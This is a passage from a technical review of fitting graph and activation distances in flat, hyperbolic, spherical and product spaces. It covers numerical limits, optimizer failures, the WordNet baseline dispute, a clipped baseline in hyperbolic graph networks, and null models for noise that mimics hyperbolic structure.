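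They kept the total dimension at about 100 to give every signature the same capacity. For most of these graphs, that is more capacity than the data can use. The median graph in Reactome, the largest of the five databases, has 24 nodes, which gives 276 distances to fit with 2,400 coordinates. Coordinates outnumber distances in any graph of up to 200 nodes. More dimensions would not have helped flat space, because a graph with a tripod or a four-cycle cannot fit exactly in flat space of any dimension. The lower distortion in product spaces is therefore good evidence that the graph distances are not flat, but weaker evidence for any particular signature.

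Only 1,696 of the graphs, or 54 percent, had a single best signature. For the other 1,438, two or more signatures tied for the lowest distortion, possibly because several had more capacity than the graph needed. McNeela and colleagues left the tied graphs out of their later experiments.

In those experiments, McNeela and colleagues trained graph neural networks to predict missing interactions, starting from the fitted points. The network built on product spaces did better than the flat ones on edges held out from the pathways. But those edges were also used to tune the networks, with 324 possible settings for the product network and 108 for each flat one. On interactions from STRING, a separate database not used in the tuning, one flat network was clearly the best, while the product network and the other flat ones were close to random guessing. They suggest that the product representations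 may have overfitted the pathway graphs. They also point out that STRING includes interactions unrelated to a given pathway, so some of the errors may not be real.

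## Telling a poor geometry from a failed optimization

Even when parameters are counted fairly, the optimizer may not find the best fit in each space. If it stops early in one space, the excess error looks like a property of that space's geometry. Published comparisons contain such failures in both curved fits and flat baselines.

### Running out of digits

At curvature −1, a point at distance r from the origin of the Poincaré ball has length tanh(r/2) = 1 − 2/(eʳ + 1), so for large r it lies about 2e⁻ʳ from the edge. In double precision, the 64-bit format most scientific software uses, the largest number below 1 is 1 − 2⁻⁵³. Setting 2e⁻ʳ = 2⁻⁵³ gives r = 54 ln 2 ≈ 37.4. Beyond about that distance, the computer rounds the length to 1, which places the point on the edge, infinitely far from the origin.

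Accuracy declines well before the limit. A change of 2⁻⁵³ in a coordinate moves a point by about 0.0006 at r = 30, 0.09 at r = 35 and 0.65 at r = 37.

The hyperboloid has a different weakness. A point's first coordinate is cosh r, its other coordinates have a combined length of sinh r, and the difference of the two squares must be 1. Once cosh² r exceeds 2⁵³, at r ≈ 19.1, double precision cannot represent a difference of 1. The limits are much lower in single precision, the 32-bit format common in neural-network software.

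| | Double precision | Single precision |
|---|---|---|
| Poincaré ball | 37.4 | 17.3 |
| Hyperboloid | 19.1 | 9.0 |

*The Numerical Stability of Hyperbolic Representation Learning* (Mishne, Wan and colleagues, 2023) gives the double-precision limits as about r = 38 for the Poincaré ball and r = 19 for the hyperboloid. It calls the ball's limit hard and the hyperboloid's soft, because a program can still calculate with hyperboloid coordinates beyond r = 19, although it can no longer verify that the point is on the surface. Miller and colleagues mention a practical limit of about 700 for their Poincaré drawings, which is roughly where eʳ overflows, but the ball coordinate already rounds to 1 near r = 37.

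These limits restrict which trees a fit can represent. With the root at the origin and edges of length 5, which gave the tripod a distortion of 1.03, seven levels fit in the ball in double precision. Software often sets a tighter limit. Nickel and Kiela move any point that leaves the ball back to about 10⁻⁵ inside the edge, where r ≈ 12.2. Only two levels of the same tree fit within that radius.

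### Steps that shrink or stall

Nickel and Kiela update a point θ in the ball by multiplying the ordinary gradient by (1 − ‖θ‖²)²/4. At r = 10 this factor is about 8 × 10⁻⁹. That is the right size in exact arithmetic, because coordinates near the edge need to change very little to cover a given hyperbolic distance. On a computer, the change can be smaller than the rounding error, so the point does not move.

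Mishne and colleagues calculate that this can happen in the ball from about r = 19, which makes much of the region that the ball can represent useless for optimization. Their estimate assumes that the ordinary gradient is bounded. The gradient of a distance-based loss grows toward the edge of the ball, so a fit that uses one may stall only farther out.

They also fitted eight artificial trees in the hyperbolic plane with three coordinate systems. The third, which they call Euclidean, stores each point as an ordinary vector whose length and direction give the point's distance and direction from the origin. The distances between points are still hyperbolic, so this is not a flat fit. The table gives the worst-case distortion for four of the trees, with the largest fitted distance in brackets.

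| | Poincaré ball | Hyperboloid | Ordinary vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree 1 | 4.05 (4.9) | 2.45 (10.2) | 2.32 (10.9) |
| Tree 5 | 2.03 (4.3) | 1.28 (7.4) | 1.20 (8.9) |
| Tree 6 | 50.5 (4.3) | 22.0 (8.9) | 22.4 (9.8) |
| Tree 7 | 8.65 (5.1) | 3.77 (19.2) | 1.78 (19.8) |

The ball did worse than the hyperboloid on all eight trees. A researcher who tried only the ball would have underestimated hyperbolic space's fit to tree 7 by a factor of almost five.

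Mishne and colleagues attribute the ball's results to vanishing gradients. However, they prove that gradient descent takes the same steps in the ball and on the hyperboloid in exact arithmetic, and they used the same starting points and learning rate for both, so only rounding should make the results differ. Rounding is unlikely to be the cause, because a largest distance of 5 puts the outermost points about 2.5 from the center, at ball coordinates near 0.85, where double precision is accurate enough. The two programs probably differed in some other way.

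Hyperbolic embeddings can also stall in a second way, whatever coordinate system is used. If two points lie at distance r from the origin in perpendicular directions, and one moves sideways by a small amount, the distance between them changes in flat space by 0.71 times that amount, whatever r is. In hyperbolic space the factor is 0.54 at r = 1 and only 0.00009 at r = 10. The loss therefore barely depends on the directions of points far from the origin in hyperbolic space, so branches that start in the wrong order tend to stay that way.

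Nickel and Kiela's training schedule reduces this problem. They start all points near the origin, with coordinates between −0.001 and 0.001, and use a tenth of the usual learning rate for the first ten epochs (passes through the data). The points can then settle into good directions before they move outward.

### Opposite points, local minima and learning rates

On a sphere, the distance from a given point is greatest at the opposite point and falls at the same rate in every direction from there, so its gradient is undefined at the opposite point. If two items are 4 apart in the data but the sphere has radius 1, the largest possible distance is 3.14, and the optimizer pushes the two points toward opposite positions, overshoots and reverses. De Sa and colleagues recommend squaring the distances to handle points that coincide, but this leaves the gradient undefined at opposite points. Rounding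 can also push the dot product of two opposite unit vectors slightly below −1, where the arccosine is undefined.

*Computationally Tractable Riemannian Manifolds for Graph Embeddings* (2020) tests several curved spaces on networks and reports that closed spaces, such as spheres, were generally hard to optimize.

Any space can have local minima, which are placements that no small movement improves. Suppose A, B and C belong on a line in that order, with distances AB = 1, BC = 1 and AC = 2. If the optimizer starts with A in the middle, it settles with A 1/3 from B and 4/3 from C. A perfect fit exists, but the optimizer stays at a stress of 0.47 because B cannot pass A without first raising the stress. In a plane, A can move off the line, and the stress falls at once. Nickel and Kiela give a similar reason for using more than two dimensions even for a single hierarchy, which is that the extra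 freedom can make a good embedding easier to find.

The best learning rate also differs between spaces. Bansal and Benton (2021), in *Comparing Euclidean and Hyperbolic Embeddings on the WordNet Nouns Hypernymy Graph*, tried rates from 0.01 to 1,000 in 20 dimensions and chose 0.5 for flat space and 5.0 for both hyperbolic coordinate systems. A study that tunes the rate in one space and reuses it in the others gives the first space an advantage.

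### The flat-limit check

A curved fit with adjustable curvature approaches the flat fit as the curvature goes to zero, so if it scores worse than the flat fit, it has not reached its optimum. Readers can apply this check to published scores if both fits used the same distances and the same measure.

For the cycle of 40 nodes, Gu and colleagues reported an average distortion of 0.1638 in H^3 and 0.1064 in E^3. The hyperbolic fit therefore fails the check. A calculation that uses only the size of the graph shows by how much. Place the nodes evenly around a circle of radius a in the plane. Two nodes that are k steps apart on the cycle are then 2a sin(πk/40) apart, and the average distortion is

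(1/39) [2 Σ |2a sin(πk/40)/k − 1| + |2a/20 − 1|],

where k runs from 1 to 19 and the last term is for the opposite node. The minimum is about 0.103, at a = 6.93. Neighbors are then 1.09 apart, nodes nine steps apart have exactly the right distance, and opposite nodes are 13.9 apart instead of 20.

A small enough copy of this circle in H^3, with its distances scaled back up, also scores 0.103. The published hyperbolic figure is 59 percent higher, and the difference is due to the optimizer (or a restriction on the scale) rather than the geometry. A circle in the hyperbolic plane would score the published 0.1638 if its radius were about 1.1 times the radius of curvature. If the fit had roughly that shape, increasing the radius of curvature would have lowered the error.

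A plain circle also scores 0.103 on He and colleagues' 96-node cycle, less than half of their hyperbolic score. The spherical fits to trees in both studies fail the check too. For example, Gu and colleagues' tree scored 0.1605 in S^3 and 0.1483 in E^3.

In *Spherical Graph Drawing by Multi-dimensional Scaling* (2022), a network of characters from *Les Misérables* had a distortion of 0.225 in flat space, 0.255 on the sphere and 0.196 in hyperbolic space. The distortion was higher on the sphere than in flat space because the sphere's scale was restricted or the optimization didn't find the best fit, so the difference is not evidence that a sphere suits the network less well than a plane.

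Tree 7 in Mishne and colleagues is another example. They averaged the ratio of fitted to original distance, averaged the inverse ratio, and multiplied the two averages, so a perfect fit scores 1 and overall scale does not matter. The flat drawing they started from scored 1.2108, and the finished fit in the ball scored slightly worse, at 1.2145. This may be partly because they minimized a different loss.

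A fit can pass the check and still be poor. *Computationally Tractable Riemannian Manifolds* includes a strongly tree-like network called web-edu. In three dimensions, its average distortion was 0.245 in both flat and hyperbolic space, and in six dimensions it was 0.143 in both. Hyperbolic space can fit a tree far better than that, so the hyperbolic optimizer apparently stayed near the flat limit.

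The angles of the fitted triangles support this explanation. The angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees in flat space and to less in hyperbolic space. Among the fits with the lowest average distortion, the hyperbolic ones generally had triangles with angle sums close to 180 degrees, which means they were almost flat. Dividing every distance by the largest one during data preparation may be responsible, because this tends to hide curvature.

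### A flat fit that may have failed

The check cannot detect a failed optimization in flat space, but an unexpectedly large advantage for both kinds of curvature is a warning sign of one. For a power-grid network embedded in ten dimensions, Gu and colleagues reported an average distortion of 0.0917 in flat space, 0.0388 in hyperbolic space and 0.0500 on a sphere.

When curvature is close to zero, usually only one sign of curvature improves on the best flat fit. For both signs to cut that fit's error by almost half, the sign that does worse near zero would have to do much better at a larger curvature. This can happen in a network with both branches and loops, but a simpler explanation is that the flat optimizer stopped before reaching the best fit.

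Results in *Computationally Tractable Riemannian Manifolds for Graph Embeddings* favor this explanation. The paper reports an average distortion of 0.061 for a power network in six flat dimensions. Any placement in E^6 is also a placement in E^10, so the lowest possible average distortion in E^10 is at most 0.061. If both papers use the same network and the same definition of average distortion, the distortion Gu and colleagues got in flat space was at least 50 percent above the optimum.

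It is unknown how much of the curved spaces' advantage would remain with a better flat fit. In the later paper, hyperbolic space was clearly ahead in three dimensions (0.068 compared with 0.119) but only slightly ahead in six (0.060 compared with 0.061).

The size of the hyperbolic fit would provide a further test. After centering, the fitted points can be copied into flat space with their directions and distances from the center unchanged. If every point lies within a dimensionless radius ρ of the center, the distance between any two copies is between ρ/sinh ρ and 1 times the hyperbolic distance. At ρ = 0.5, distances shrink by at most 4 percent. A hyperbolic power-grid fit with ρ below about 0.56 would therefore give a flat copy that scores better than 0.0917 without further optimization.

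### The WordNet dispute

The best-known case of a weak flat baseline is in the paper that introduced Poincaré embeddings. Nickel and Kiela trained embeddings on WordNet's noun hierarchy and tested whether each noun's more general terms ranked among its nearest points. They reported that hyperbolic embeddings did much better than flat ones at every dimension from 5 to 200. Bansal and Benton repeated the experiment with the released code, retuned the learning rates and trained for 1,500 epochs. The table gives mean average precision in percent (higher is better).

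| Dimensions | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, original | 2.4 | 5.9 | 8.7 | 14.0 | 16.2 | 16.8 |
| Flat, rerun | 2.7 | 4.5 | 11.2 | 88.9 | 91.7 | 92.2 |
| Flat, rerun inside the unit ball | 2.4 | 5.0 | 7.6 | 10.6 | 12.0 | 12.5 |
| Poincaré ball, rerun | 85.6 | 88.7 | 89.1 | 89.3 | 89.2 | 89.3 |

In 50 dimensions, the flat score rose from 14.0 to 88.9, almost matching the hyperbolic score. In 20 or fewer dimensions, hyperbolic space still scored much higher.

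When users asked about the discrepancy, the original authors replied that a regularization method had affected the flat embeddings and that they had since turned it off by default. Bansal and Benton suspected that this method had confined the flat vectors to the unit ball, a constraint that the Poincaré ball needs but flat space does not. Adding the constraint to the rerun brought back the low scores. In 50 dimensions, it also raised the mean rank (the average position of the correct term) from 1.8 to 1,276, close to the original 1,281.

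Varying the maximum vector length in 100 dimensions supported the same conclusion. Precision rose from 11.2 at a maximum length of 1 to 38.3 at 2 and 92.3 at 5. A penalty on long vectors, a more common form of regularization, had almost no effect even at high strength. Bansal and Benton still leave it to the original authors to confirm the cause.

The optimization caused the failure, because good flat embeddings exist inside the unit ball. Mean average precision depends only on the order of the distances, so shrinking the unconfined 100-dimensional embedding to fit inside the ball would leave its score at 91.7. But the training loss also depends on the sizes of the distances, and the optimizer did not find such an embedding under the constraint.

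In the original results, flat embeddings in 200 dimensions scored 49.0 on links left out of training but only 16.8 when reconstructing the full hierarchy. This is a warning sign, because a working fit would normally do better on links it was trained to reproduce.

Bansal and Benton conclude that flat embeddings outperform Poincaré embeddings when they have enough dimensions. The flat-limit check suggests that geometry is not the reason. A small copy of the flat embedding in hyperbolic space keeps the same order of distances, apart from near-ties, so 100-dimensional hyperbolic space can also score about 91.7, but the rerun reached only 89.2. In their later paper on the hyperboloid, Nickel and Kiela had reported 92.8 in only ten dimensions, compared with 88.6 in the rerun. Bansal and Benton think a more thorough search over training settings explains the higher figure.

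### The same constraint in a graph-learning baseline

Katsman and Gilbert found the same restriction in the code for an influential 2019 paper on hyperbolic graph neural networks. One line scaled the vectors of the flat baselines to lie inside the unit ball. They suggest the line was left over from an implementation of the Poincaré ball.

They removed the line and made a small change to prevent numerical overflow. The baseline was a multilayer perceptron, a simple network that uses each node's features but not the graph. The table compares it with the hyperbolic network from the 2019 paper. Link prediction is scored by area under the ROC curve, where 50 is chance, and classification by F1, which combines precision and recall.

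| Task | Flat, with the line | Flat, without it | Hyperbolic network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease, link prediction | 72.6 | 98.7 | 90.8 |
| Disease, node classification | 28.8 | 80.3 | 74.5 |
| Airport, link prediction | 89.8 | 96.4 | 96.4 |
| Airport, node classification | 68.6 | 95.9 | 90.6 |

On the Disease graph, a flat network that makes no use of the graph's tree structure predicted links better than the hyperbolic network did, even though the graph is a perfect tree and should favor hyperbolic space. Several later papers used the same experimental setup, including its weak baseline. Later hyperbolic models still beat the corrected baseline on Disease node classification, with scores of up to 96.0.

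Ordinary undertuning had a much smaller effect. On WN18RR, a hierarchical knowledge graph, further tuning raised the better flat model's main ranking score from 0.463 to 0.466. The best hyperbolic model scored 0.472, so the tuning closed about a third of a small gap.

Katsman and Gilbert also built a task on which hyperbolic geometry should help. They generated a tree of 1,111 nodes, with ten children for every node above the bottom level, and gave the nodes random features that carry no information about the tree. A hyperbolic network scored 68.4 on link prediction, compared with 55.5 for a flat graph network and 54.4 for the perceptron. When each node's features depended strongly enough on its parent's, the perceptron solved the task without the graph.

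The scores in the WordNet dispute and this audit are not distortions, so the corrections do not show that published distortions for flat space are too high. But the same line of code would harm a distance fit even more, because no two points in the unit ball are more than 2 apart, and without a free scale the fit could not reproduce any longer distance.

### How many restarts

Running the optimizer from several random starting points protects against local minima, but some spaces need more runs than others. Suppose half of the runs in flat space find the best fit there, but only a tenth of the runs in hyperbolic space do. With five runs in each space, the chance of finding the best fit at least once is 97 percent in flat space and 41 percent in hyperbolic space. Reaching 95 percent in hyperbolic space takes 29 runs.

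A comparison of geometries needs the best score from each space, found with a similar amount of searching. *Spherical Graph Drawing* repeats each fit five times and reports the average, which describes how well the optimizer usually does. *Computationally Tractable Riemannian Manifolds* reports the best score over several losses and settings, which is closer to what the space can achieve.

Agreement between runs does not rule out a shared fault. Bansal and Benton trained 50-dimensional embeddings from three random starts, and the scores in each space had a standard deviation below half a point. Runs confined to the unit ball could agree just as closely and all be wrong, because every restart keeps that constraint.

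### A procedure for checking the fits

1. Search the code for any step that clips, normalizes or projects the points, and remove it wherever the space does not require it. Use double precision, and record the largest radius in each fit so that points near a numerical limit are easy to spot.

2. Tune the learning rate separately for each space and each dimension, using the reported measure as the loss wherever possible. If the best rate is at the end of the range, widen the range.

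3. Fit flat space first, from classical scaling and from many random starts. Continue until several runs reach the same lowest score. If only one run reaches it, a better fit may still be undiscovered.

4. Start a curved fit from a shrunken copy of the best flat fit. Center the flat points y, and choose R so that the farthest is at a dimensionless radius of 0.1. With s = ‖y‖/R, the starting point on the hyperboloid is (cosh s, sinh s · y/‖y‖). On the sphere, cosine and sine replace cosh and sinh. After multiplication by R, every distance is within 0.2 percent of its flat value, so the curved fit begins with almost the same score as the flat one. Keep the best placement found along the way, in case a later step makes it worse.

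5. Adjust the curvature κ itself rather than R in that fit. When R is large, changing it hardly alters κ = ±1/R², and the optimizer may stay at the flat limit. Also start curved fits from the exact method's result and from random points near the origin, since the best curved placement may look nothing like the flat one.

6. Start new flat fits from the best curved placements, copied into flat space by direction and distance from the center. If one of them beats the earlier flat score, the earlier fit had failed. This is the most direct way to settle a case like the power grid.

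7. Run planted controls. Draw as many points as there are real items from flat, spherical and hyperbolic space in turn, with dimensionless radii similar to those of the real fits. Calculate their exact distances and fit each set in all three spaces with the same settings as the real data. In six dimensions, the lowest possible errors are:

| Points drawn from | Fit in E^6 | Fit in S^6 | Fit in H^6 |
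|---|---|---|---|
| E^6 | 0 | 0, in the flat limit | 0, in the flat limit |
| S^6 | above 0 | 0 | no higher than in E^6 |
| H^6 | above 0 | no higher than in E^6 | 0 |

Where the table has a zero, any error comes from the optimizer, and a difference of similar size in the real data is not evidence about geometry. The artificial graphs of Gu and colleagues can also serve as controls. Their spherical fit to the cycle was nearly exact, but their hyperbolic fit to the tree missed the best possible score by about 0.03. That is more than the 0.0194 by which H^5 × S^5 beat H^10 on the Facebook network. The comparison is only rough because the graphs and dimensions differ. A control of the same size and dimension as the Facebook network would show whether the optimizer fell similarly short there.

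Exact distances are easier to fit than those in real data, so a second set of controls should add random errors to the distances. The errors should be large enough that the fit in the correct space is about as poor as the best fit to the real data.

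## Noise that looks hyperbolic, and the controls for it

A comparison can mislead even when the embeddings have equal numbers of parameters and the fits are well optimized. Independent random points with many coordinates are nearly equidistant, and hyperbolic space reproduces nearly equal distances far better than a flat space of the same low dimension. Activations often have thousands of coordinates, so this effect may explain part or all of any advantage hyperbolic space shows.

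### One hundred equidistant points

If two points have D coordinates drawn independently from a normal distribution with variance 1, each coordinate of their difference has variance 2, so the squared distance between them has mean 2D and standard deviation 2√(2D). The distance is therefore about √(2D), with a standard deviation of about 1 and a relative spread of about 1/√(2D). For D = 4,096, the distance is about 90.5 and the relative spread is about 1.1 percent.

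Points that are exactly equidistant from each other fit a star-shaped tree. An extra node at the center connects to every point by an edge of the same length, so all paths between points are equally long. The tree has a single level, and no two points are more closely related than any other two.

Suppose a data set has 100 points, all equally far apart. Scale a fit in the plane so that the smallest fitted distance is 1, and call the largest M. Discs of diameter 1 around the fitted points do not overlap, and together they lie in a region at most M + 1 across. No plane region of that diameter has a larger area than a disc, so

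100 · π/4 ≤ π(M + 1)²/4,

which gives M ≥ 9. The original distances are all equal, so M is also the worst-case distortion.

In H^2 with curvature −1, the points can go on a circle of radius r around the origin. Two points an angle θ apart on that circle are at a distance d given by

sinh(d/2) = sinh r · sin(θ/2),

or about 2r + 2 ln sin(θ/2) when r is large. The angle enters only through a logarithm. At r = 30, opposite points are 60 apart and neighbors, separated by an angle of only 3.6 degrees, are still 53.1 apart. The distortion is 60/53.1 = 1.13.

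| Placement of 100 equidistant points | Worst-case distortion |
|---|---|
| Flat plane, evenly spaced on a circle | 31.8 |
| Flat plane, 10-by-10 square grid | 12.7 |
| Flat plane, any placement | at least 9 |
| H^2, circle of radius 5 | 3.16 |
| H^2, circle of radius 10 | 1.53 |
| H^2, circle of radius 30 | 1.13 |

Rounding limits the hyperboloid to a radius of about 19 in double precision, but even there the distortion is only 1.22.

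The hyperbolic advantage persists in higher dimensions. Random points on a sphere centered at the origin of E^10 reproduce equal distances with a stress of about 0.165, compared with about 0.006 for random points at radius 30 in H^10. An eleventh flat dimension lowers the flat-space stress by less than 0.01, so adding a dimension to control for parameter count would not reveal the problem. Testing on held-out distances would not reveal it either, because a fit that makes all distances nearly equal predicts the missing ones well.

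Hyperbolic space really does describe these distances more compactly. But the advantage reflects the high dimension of the noise and says nothing about hierarchy.

### Effective dimension

The coordinates of real activations are correlated and have unequal variances, which makes the distances less uniform. Let λ₁, λ₂ and so on be the variances along the principal components, the perpendicular directions in which the data are uncorrelated. For Gaussian data, the relative spread of the distances is about 1/√(2D_eff), where

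D_eff = (Σλ)² / Σλ².

This effective dimension equals D when all the variances are equal. If one direction carries half the variance, the effective dimension is at most 4 and the spread is roughly 35 percent or more, however many coordinates there are. Murtagh (2008), in *The Remarkable Simplicity of Very High Dimensional Data*, cites a result by Ahn and colleagues that a fixed number of points approaches equal spacing as D grows if Σλ²/(Σλ)² goes to zero, which means that the effective dimension grows without limit.

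Murtagh measured how often triangles among random points look hierarchical. Distances that come from a hierarchy whose leaves are all equally deep form an ultrametric, in which every triangle is either equilateral or isosceles with a short base. Murtagh sampled 300 triangles from 100 Gaussian points and counted those that met this condition to within 2 degrees.

| Coordinates | Isosceles, short base | Equilateral | Total |
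|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| 200 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| 2,000 | 0.04 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| 20,000 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Murtagh concludes that very high-dimensional data have a simple, hierarchical structure. The middle columns seem to support a weaker conclusion, because every triangle that passed at 20,000 coordinates was equilateral, so the only hierarchy present was the star.

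Noise can also make a flat ring fit hyperbolic space better than the plane. Damrich and colleagues study a ring of radius 1 in 50 dimensions, with noise of standard deviation 0.25 in every coordinate. Without noise, the ring's straight-line distances would fit the plane exactly. The noise adds 2 × 50 × 0.25² = 6.25 to the average squared distance between points, so neighbors are about 2.5 apart and opposite points are about 3.2 apart instead of 2. For 100 evenly spaced points, ignoring random variation around these averages, the area argument gives a distortion of at least 7.0 in the plane. Placing them on a circle of radius 16 in H^2 gives a distortion of 1.15.

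### The four-point measure

Gromov hyperbolicity, which needs no fit, has the same weakness. Four items can be split into two pairs in three ways, and each split gives a sum of the two distances within the pairs. The four-point value δ is half the difference between the two largest sums, which is zero in a tree. The classical measure is the maximum of δ over all sets of four, so a single set can determine it. Yim and Gilbert (2024), in *Fitting trees to ℓ1-hyperbolic distances*, note that this maximum cannot distinguish a tree with one cycle attached from a cycle alone. They use the average of δ instead, and show that a small average guarantees that some tree fits the distances with a small total error. They also found that several standard "hierarchical" data sets fit trees much worse than artificial tree-like data do.

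A small average hyperbolicity does not show that a space is hyperbolic, because noise can also produce it. Gilbert and Yim (2024) show in *Hyperbolicity, slimness, and minsize, on average* that the average goes to zero for Gaussian points in flat space as the dimension grows. They warn that a researcher could mistake such data for a sample from a hyperbolic space. The triangles between the points do not become thin, however. If the sides have length √2, their midpoints are about 0.71 apart, whereas in a star they would all coincide at the center. A distance matrix cannot reveal this difference because it does not include the midpoints.

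For independent Gaussian points with unit variance, each of the three sums is a shared random term plus an independent error with a standard deviation of about 1. The largest of the three errors exceeds the middle one by 0.85 on average, so δ averages about 0.42. At D = 4,096, that is 0.005 of the typical distance. A researcher who expects values between 0 and 1 would call the data almost perfectly tree-like.

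*A quantitative tree-likeness bound from average hyperbolicity* (Yim, 2026) gives the latest guarantee, which applies to similarities between 0 and b, such as the length of the shared part of two items' paths from a root. If the similarities have average hyperbolicity h, some tree reproduces them with a mean error of at most 2.85(b²h)^(1/3). The bound does not depend on the number of items, but guaranteeing a mean error of 0.1b requires a very small h, below about 0.00004b. The tree can also have any depth, so it may be just a star.

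δ also has an upper limit for straight-line distances, which matters when interpreting published values. We divide all distances by the largest one, the diameter, so that none exceeds 1. We label the four points W, X, Y and Z so that the largest sum is P = |WY| + |XZ|, the second largest is Q = |WX| + |YZ| and the smallest is R = |XY| + |ZW|. Let a be the longer and b the shorter of the two distances in P.

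1. Going from W to Y by way of X, and then by way of Z, shows that 2|WY| ≤ Q + R. The same bound holds for |XZ|, so 2a ≤ Q + R ≤ 2Q. Therefore Q ≥ a, and P − Q ≤ b.
2. Ptolemy's inequality for points in flat space gives ab ≤ |WX||YZ| + |XY||ZW|. Each product on the right is at most a quarter of the square of its sum, so ab ≤ Q²/4 + R²/4 ≤ Q²/2. Therefore P − Q ≤ a + b − √(2ab).
3. If b is at most 2 − √2, the first bound gives P − Q ≤ 2 − √2. If b is larger, the second bound increases with both a and b, so its maximum is at a = b = 1, where it is also 2 − √2.

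So δ is at most (2 − √2)/2 ≈ 0.293 of the diameter, a value that the corners of a square attain. For distances in general, the first step alone gives a limit of 0.5, which the four-cycle attains. Some researchers report 2δ divided by the diameter, which doubles the limits to 0.586 and 1. (Doubling would not explain the values near 1 that Yang and colleagues report, because they use straight-line distances.)

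A value of 0.1 on straight-line distances is therefore a third of the maximum, not a tenth. Whether that is low for a given layer depends on the value that noise with the same effective dimension would produce.

### Null models for activations

A null model provides artificial data that lack the structure under test. Running the whole procedure on these data shows what result it gives when there is no hierarchy to find. Planted controls instead test whether the optimizer recovers a known geometry.

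Two papers on language models show how much the choice of null model matters. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in LLMs* reported that, in Gemma-2B, the vector for a category such as "animal" is perpendicular to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal", and that groups of categories form simplices (the higher-dimensional relatives of triangles). These vectors came from the unembeddings, which the model uses to score possible next tokens. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* found the same geometry with nonsense categories made of unrelated words, and again with random, untrained unembeddings. It attributes this to the 2,048 dimensions, in which the cosine between two random vectors has a standard deviation of only 1/√2,048 ≈ 0.022, and to whitening, a rescaling that makes the vectors even closer to perpendicular.

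In the discussion of *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, one of the original researchers agreed that the first experiments lacked sufficient baselines and described a new one that pairs each category with a random parent. With random parents, the perpendicular pattern disappeared, so high dimension alone could not explain it. This result is compatible with the critique's, because the critique's argument requires only that the words of the smaller category all belong to the larger one, and a random parent breaks this nesting. Neither baseline establishes that the model learned the hierarchy.

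Four null models are useful for distances between activations. Each keeps some properties of the real data and removes others.

| Null model | Keeps | Removes |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian data with the same covariance | variances, correlations, effective dimension | clusters, branches, loops, outliers |
| Activations shuffled within each coordinate | the exact values in each coordinate | all relations between coordinates |
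| Untrained network, same inputs | architecture, input text, token positions | everything learned |
| Clusters without hierarchy | number, size and spread of clusters | relations between clusters, structure inside them |

**Gaussian data** are the most direct control for distance concentration, but their covariance must be estimated from many more activations than the fit uses. Suppose the real data are pure noise in 4,096 dimensions and the covariance is estimated from the same 100 items used in the fit. The estimate has an effective dimension of only about 98, because 100 points can vary in at most 99 directions. The artificial distances then have a spread of 7 percent instead of 1.1 percent. This makes them less star-like than the real distances, so pure noise may show a larger hyperbolic advantage than its control. With 100,000 activations, the estimated effective dimension is about 3,900,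 which is close enough to 4,096.

**Shuffled activations** are made by randomly reassigning values among items, separately for each coordinate. This keeps coordinates with extreme values, which a Gaussian control would smooth out, and leaves the sum of all squared distances unchanged. But removing correlations usually raises the effective dimension and makes the distances more equal, so real activations that contain a hierarchy can show a smaller hyperbolic advantage than the shuffled ones. The result also depends on the coordinate system, although the original distances do not. Shuffling along the principal components instead avoids most of the change in effective dimension, if the components, too, come from a large sample.

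Shuffling the entries of the distance matrix is a much weaker control. It destroys the consistency that distances between any set of points must have, so even structureless points can look geometric compared with the shuffled matrix.

An untrained network can serve as a control. Its random weights still turn similar inputs into similar activations, so two sentences that share many words may lie close together before any training. Normalization and position encoding also shape the distances. If an untrained network shows the same hyperbolic advantage as a trained one, training did not create it. The structure may still be real, since it could already be present in the inputs. Testing several random initializations shows how much the advantage varies by chance.

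Clustered data can look hyperbolic even when the clusters have no hierarchy. Suppose items in the same cluster are all a distance s apart, and items in different clusters are all a larger distance t apart. These distances fit a tree exactly, with an edge of length s/2 from each item to its cluster's node and an edge of length (t − s)/2 from each cluster node to a common center. Hyperbolic space can fit that tree with a distortion as close to 1 as desired, even though the clusters are all equally far from one another.

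Murtagh's simulations come close to this case. They used two clusters of 100 points each in 20,000 dimensions. Every coordinate had a mean of 0 in one cluster and 10 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. Distances are then about 200 within a cluster and about 1,430 between clusters. In the first run, 74 percent of the sampled triangles were isosceles with a short base and 22 percent were equilateral. Two equal clusters with no other structure would give 75 and 25 percent.

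To build the control from real activations, a researcher can cluster them, move the cluster centers until they are equidistant, and replace the points in each cluster with Gaussian noise of the same covariance. The average squared distance between centers should stay the same. Because the researcher chooses the number of clusters, the control should be repeated with several different numbers. To support a claim that a model represents a taxonomy of several levels, the real activations should favor hyperbolic space more than the control does. This difference isn't needed to claim only that the model groups its inputs.

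### Comparing the gap with the null gaps

The quantity to compare is the gap, the flat distortion minus the hyperbolic distortion. For each null model:

1. Generate 99 artificial data sets with as many items as the real one.
2. Fit each in both spaces with the same distance, preparation, dimension, curvature search and number of starts as the real data.
3. Record the gap for each data set.
4. Count the null gaps that are at least as large as the real one. If there are k of them, the p-value is (k + 1)/100.

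If the real gap exceeds all 99 null gaps, the p-value is 0.01. The p-value does not measure the size of the difference, so it is best reported with the median null gap and the distortions in both spaces. Suppose the real data have an average distortion of 0.20 in flat space and 0.12 in hyperbolic space, a gap of 0.08. If the null gaps from Gaussian data run from 0.07 to 0.10, noise explains the result. If they cluster around 0.02, most of the gap needs another explanation, and the cluster control is the next one to try.

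A gap inside the null range does not rule out a hierarchy, because noise may account for so much of every distance that a real tree no longer affects the comparison. If the same item can be measured repeatedly, averaging the measurements would reduce the noise and give the test more power.

The procedure can also test an advantage for a spherical or product space. Testing a product space requires running the full signature search on every artificial data set, which may limit how many data sets a researcher can use.

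### Tests from rankings and holes

Two tests avoid fitting coordinates to the data. They compare summaries of the distance matrix with the same summaries for simulated points.

Tabaghi and colleagues also ran the ranking test described earlier on a random tree of 10,000 nodes, drawing a million subsets of 10 and of 20 nodes. For each subset, they counted how many pairs, starting from the farthest, were needed to include every node. These counts matched those for random points in H^2 better than those for points in E^2 or S^2, even after the researchers added noise to the distances and scrambled the ranking.

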